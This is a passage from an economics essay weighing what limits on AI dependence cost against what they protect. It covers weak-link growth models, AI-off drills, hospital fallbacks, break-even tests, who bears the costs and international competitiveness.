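*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies similar reasoning to whole economies, describing production as a chain held back by its weakest links. For example, computers can now invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) gives a historical example from Jones's article. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year.

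Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this into equations. A number *σ* (sigma) measures how easily the economy can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. If machines became infinitely productive at everything except a share *m* of the economy, output would grow by a factor of

(1 ÷ *m*)^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*))

This equals 1 ÷ *m* when *σ* is one half, the same ceiling as in the speed-up formula. Jones and Tonetti prefer a *σ* of 0.3. If people had to keep doing 5% of the work, output would rise only 3.6-fold with that value, compared with 20-fold when *σ* is one half. The formula assumes that people who lose their jobs don't move into the remaining human tasks. If they did, output would rise further, so an organisation that keeps a human step can reduce the output it loses by moving freed staff to that step.

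By the same formula, infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy, would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Many people in AI expect far more. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. The growth lost to limits also depends on these bottlenecks. If construction, courts and customers' habits already hold AI back, one more slow step would reduce growth only slightly. If AI soon removes every other bottleneck, a step that the law reserves for people could be the only one left, and it would reduce growth a great deal.

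Two results from the model show that the growth lost to a limit depends heavily on the limit's design. In the first, Jones and Tonetti suppose that US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Productivity would have risen by about 12% instead of 140%.

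 The estimate relies on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks businesses had automated by when, and it falls to 57% if *σ* is 0.1.

They also simulate a future in which people always keep 3% of tasks. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, incomes over the next 75 years are indistinguishable from those in an economy that eventually automates everything. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth explodes before 2060 under full automation, but not if people keep that 3%.

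A limit that restricts AI to the tasks it does today could therefore prevent most future growth, while one that reserves a small, fixed share of work for people might reduce growth only slightly for decades. The simulation may understate the loss from reserving a small share, though, because it leaves people the tasks that are hardest to automate. A limit meant to preserve a fallback would also reserve some work that AI already does well, so it would reduce output immediately.

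### Why drills cost less than a person in every case

Suppose a service works 20 times faster with AI and holds one three-day AI-off drill a year. It would average 19.8 times human speed over the year, so the drill reduces output by about 0.8%. Keeping a tenth of the work in every case at human speed would reduce output by 66%. The drill has a much smaller effect because it slows the service on only three days a year.

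Three days may not be enough practice. The US rule for reactor operators, which Gan and Gan describe, requires at least 56 hours in the role each quarter, or about 11% of a full-time employee's hours. If the 150 people needed for the office's minimum service in the earlier example practised that much on closed cases, customers would not wait any longer, but the practice would take the working time of about 16 full-time staff.

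Practice is cheap in this example only because the office already employs those 150 people. If AI let the office run with 30, keeping the fallback would mean paying 120 extra salaries, which would cost far more than the drills. A limit is therefore cheapest for organisations that haven't yet cut their staff.

### Capability that staff cannot match

Some AI does work better than people can, however long they take. Suppose an AI correctly diagnoses 80% of emergency cases, while doctors working without it correctly diagnose 47%.

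A rule that allowed AI to do only what staff can match would give up this gain. In an emergency department with 100 such patients a day, that would mean 33 more wrong diagnoses a day, or about 12,000 a year. If the hospital instead used the AI and became so dependent on it that its doctors got every diagnosis wrong during an outage, outages would have to total about 150 days a year to cancel the benefit.

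A real AI might improve on the doctors by much less. But even if the gain were a tenth as large, the AI would have to be down for about 24 days a year to cancel that gain. This calculation counts only diagnoses, and a hospital that can't function at all for three days will also lose patients whose diagnosis was never in doubt. The calculation is a good argument for using the AI and keeping a minimum service alongside it.

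The hospital can do both if switching off the AI returns it to the service it had before. That is plausible when the AI makes doctors more accurate at work they still have the time and means to do themselves. It is no longer true if the hospital takes twice as many patients, cuts its night staff because the AI reads the scans, or buys records software that rejects a diagnosis without an AI score. Before each of these changes, managers could ask whether the hospital would still be able to work as it did last year.

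A strict limit also makes more sense for an AI that adjusts a drug dose every hour than for one that makes a diagnosis. A diagnosis stays in the patient's notes after the AI goes down, so treatment can continue. The dosing AI has to keep working, and if no nurse could set a safe dose without it, the patient depends on it completely.

Even a well-planned addition can create some dependence. Doctors may lose skill, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy clinics. Patients who expect 80% accuracy may see a temporary return to 47% as negligence, although the hospital once considered it normal. The hospital should therefore decide in advance what accuracy it will accept during an outage.

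### A break-even test

A limit is worthwhile if the loss it prevents, multiplied by the chance of that loss, exceeds the output it sacrifices. Suppose a limit reduces yearly output by 3% and protects against a 5% yearly chance of losing one full week's output. A week is 1.9% of a year, so the limit saves an average of 5% × 1.9%, or about 0.1% of yearly output. The reduction in output is about 31 times the saving. To break even at the same 5% chance, the limit would have to prevent a loss of 3% ÷ 5%, or 60% of a year's output.

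| Yearly cost of the limit | Loss it must prevent if the yearly chance is 1% | If the chance is 5% | If the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of output | 5 weeks' output | 1 week | 2 days |
| 1% | 52 weeks | 10 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| 3% | 3 years | 31 weeks | 8 weeks |

The example favours the limit, because it assumes that the organisation would otherwise lose everything and that the limit prevents the whole loss. Developers in Italy lost only about 6% of their output during the month without ChatGPT. If a limit prevents only half of a loss, the loss has to be twice as large to justify the limit.

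Even a drill can fail this test. A yearly three-day drill for the whole service would cost 0.8% of output, so it would have to prevent a loss worth about eight weeks of output. An organisation that fears losing only a week could drill a different tenth of its work each year, at a cost of about 0.08%. It would still learn how fast people work, but it would miss faults that appear only when the whole service switches over.

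### Long, shared and permanent losses

Lost output can greatly understate harm. A household without electricity loses far more than the price of the electricity, because its food spoils and its heating stops. If the harm from each lost unit is 31 times its price, the 3% limit breaks even after one lost week. The harm might be that high for an electricity company or an intensive care unit, but it won't be for a streaming service.

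The harm also depends on who else has failed. When one insurer loses its AI, its rivals can take some of its customers, so the country loses less than the insurer does, but when all the insurers lose the same AI, no rival is left to take those customers. It can therefore make sense for a regulator to impose a limit on the whole industry even when a single firm would lose by adopting it alone.

Jones adds that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even while they slow its benefits, since damage to one link can cause large losses. The growth model's equation shows how uneven these effects can be. With *σ* at one half, if a task that accounts for a share *s* of the economy falls to a fraction *x* of its usual level, total output falls to 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *x*) of normal. The table applies the equation to software, which is about 2% of the US economy.

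| What happens to software | Change in total output, *σ* = 0.5 | Change in total output, *σ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes infinitely productive | +2% | +0.9% |
| It falls to half its usual level | −2% | −3% |
| It falls to a tenth | −15% | −51% |

Losing most of a small but essential task does much more harm than perfecting it does good. A fallback that keeps half the task going prevents most of that harm. This is a strong economic argument for a minimum service, and suggests that paying for a complete replacement would add fairly little. However, these results come from a very simple model that nobody has tested on a national software failure.

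Permanent losses can justify a limit even if they are small. If we discount future output at a rate 3 percentage points above its growth rate, a disaster that permanently lowered output by 2% would cost as much today as losing 67% of one year's output, which is above the 60% threshold. But a limit can also do permanent harm. On the same assumptions, slowing growth by a tenth of a percentage point, as the French rules may do, would cost as much as losing about 3% of output every year.

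People also dislike large losses more than an average suggests. Economists often assume that each further 1% fall in income hurts equally, however poor people have already become. Under that assumption, the threshold falls from 60% of a year's output to about 46%, which makes a limit easier to justify but doesn't change the answer for a lost week.

The 5% chance in these examples is an assumption. No country has lost a week's output to an AI failure in the four years since ChatGPT's launch. If the chance had been the same each year, anything from almost zero to about 50% would fit that record. To break even, the 3% limit would need to prevent a loss of only three weeks' output if the chance were 50%, but six years' output if it were 0.5%. The past is also a poor guide because organisations depend on AI more each year.

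A regulator who can't narrow this range could start with measures worthwhile across most of it, such as printed lists, partial drills and a ban on retiring a manual procedure before anyone has tested a replacement. An expensive limit is justified only if there is a specific reason to expect a long, shared or permanent loss.

### Who pays

Limits on size have moved money between groups as well as reducing the total. Garicano and colleagues estimate that, if wages can fall freely, France's rules for larger firms reduce workers' wages and large firms' profits by more than 1%. Small firms' profits rise by about 7%, because they escape the rules and still benefit from the lower wages.

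An AI limit would probably have similar effects. A bank would pass part of the cost to its customers, and a public hospital would pass it to taxpayers or make patients wait longer. A cap on how many hospitals one AI may serve would help smaller AI suppliers, who might lobby to keep it long after it stopped being useful.

Japan shows how existing businesses can gain control of such a rule. Guner and colleagues report that from 1982, anyone who wanted to open a large shop first had to seek the agreement of interested parties, including the small shopkeepers who would compete with it. Applications for the largest type of shop fell from 399 in 1974 to 157 in 1986. A regulator who limits AI should consult an organisation's rivals about the facts but give them no vote on whether the organisation may grow.

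A rule that starts at a certain size can also discourage growth. About 12% of French firms with exactly 49 employees stayed at that size for two years running, compared with 4% of those with 47. If a rule on AI-off drills applied only to pharmacies that serve six or more hospitals, some pharmacies would stop growing at five hospitals. The regulator could avoid this by starting with a short, cheap drill for small services and lengthening it as they grow.

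The people who benefit from a fallback are often not the ones who pay for it. In the model by Gan and Gan, an organisation that bears less than about 3% to 6% of the harm from missed errors keeps no backup skill. To address this, a government could pay for the extra staff hospitals need, as it pays for a fire service, and let banks recover the cost from their customers.

### Whether those without limits would pull ahead

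Critics of limits argue that whoever accepts one will lose to someone who doesn't. For a single firm this is often true. If an insurer keeps a tenth of the work on each claim at human speed and its AI does the rest 20 times faster, it takes nearly three times as long as a rival whose AI does everything. Customers see the faster service every day but may never notice that the rival has no fallback, so the careful insurer can go out of business before an outage in which its own fallback would have been useful.

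A law that binds every insurer in the country removes that disadvantage at home. It can also cover foreign companies that serve the country's customers, as the EU AI Act does. Hospitals, water companies and electricity networks mostly serve the people around them, so how fast rivals abroad are makes little difference to them.

How far a country would fall behind by limiting complexity depends on how fast AI makes other countries grow. If even infinite productivity in cognitive work raises GDP by less than a fifth, a country whose limits gave up a tenth of that gain would lose less than 2% of GDP. In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. A country whose limits held it to 9% would be about 17% poorer after twenty years than rivals growing at 10%, which could reduce its military strength as well as its living standards.

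Dependence on foreign AI also weakens a country. The US directive of June 12 cut foreign users off from two AI models within hours. A government whose hospitals and banks can run without a foreign supplier's AI is harder to pressure, and an attacker gains less by disabling that AI. This advantage is hard to compare with lost growth because it matters only in a crisis.

Countries could also agree on a common minimum for fallbacks. They have had international standards for bank capital since 1988, partly so that no country's banks could gain an advantage by holding less. An agreement on fallbacks would be harder to check, because reading a bank's accounts is easier than watching a hospital work for three days without AI.

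The argument that limits hurt competitiveness is strongest where speed decides who wins, as in cyber defence, some financial trading and AI research. A country that slowed its cyber defences to human speed would be easier to attack. For such systems, an independent backup AI and fewer connections to essential services would reduce growth and capability less than requiring a person at every step.
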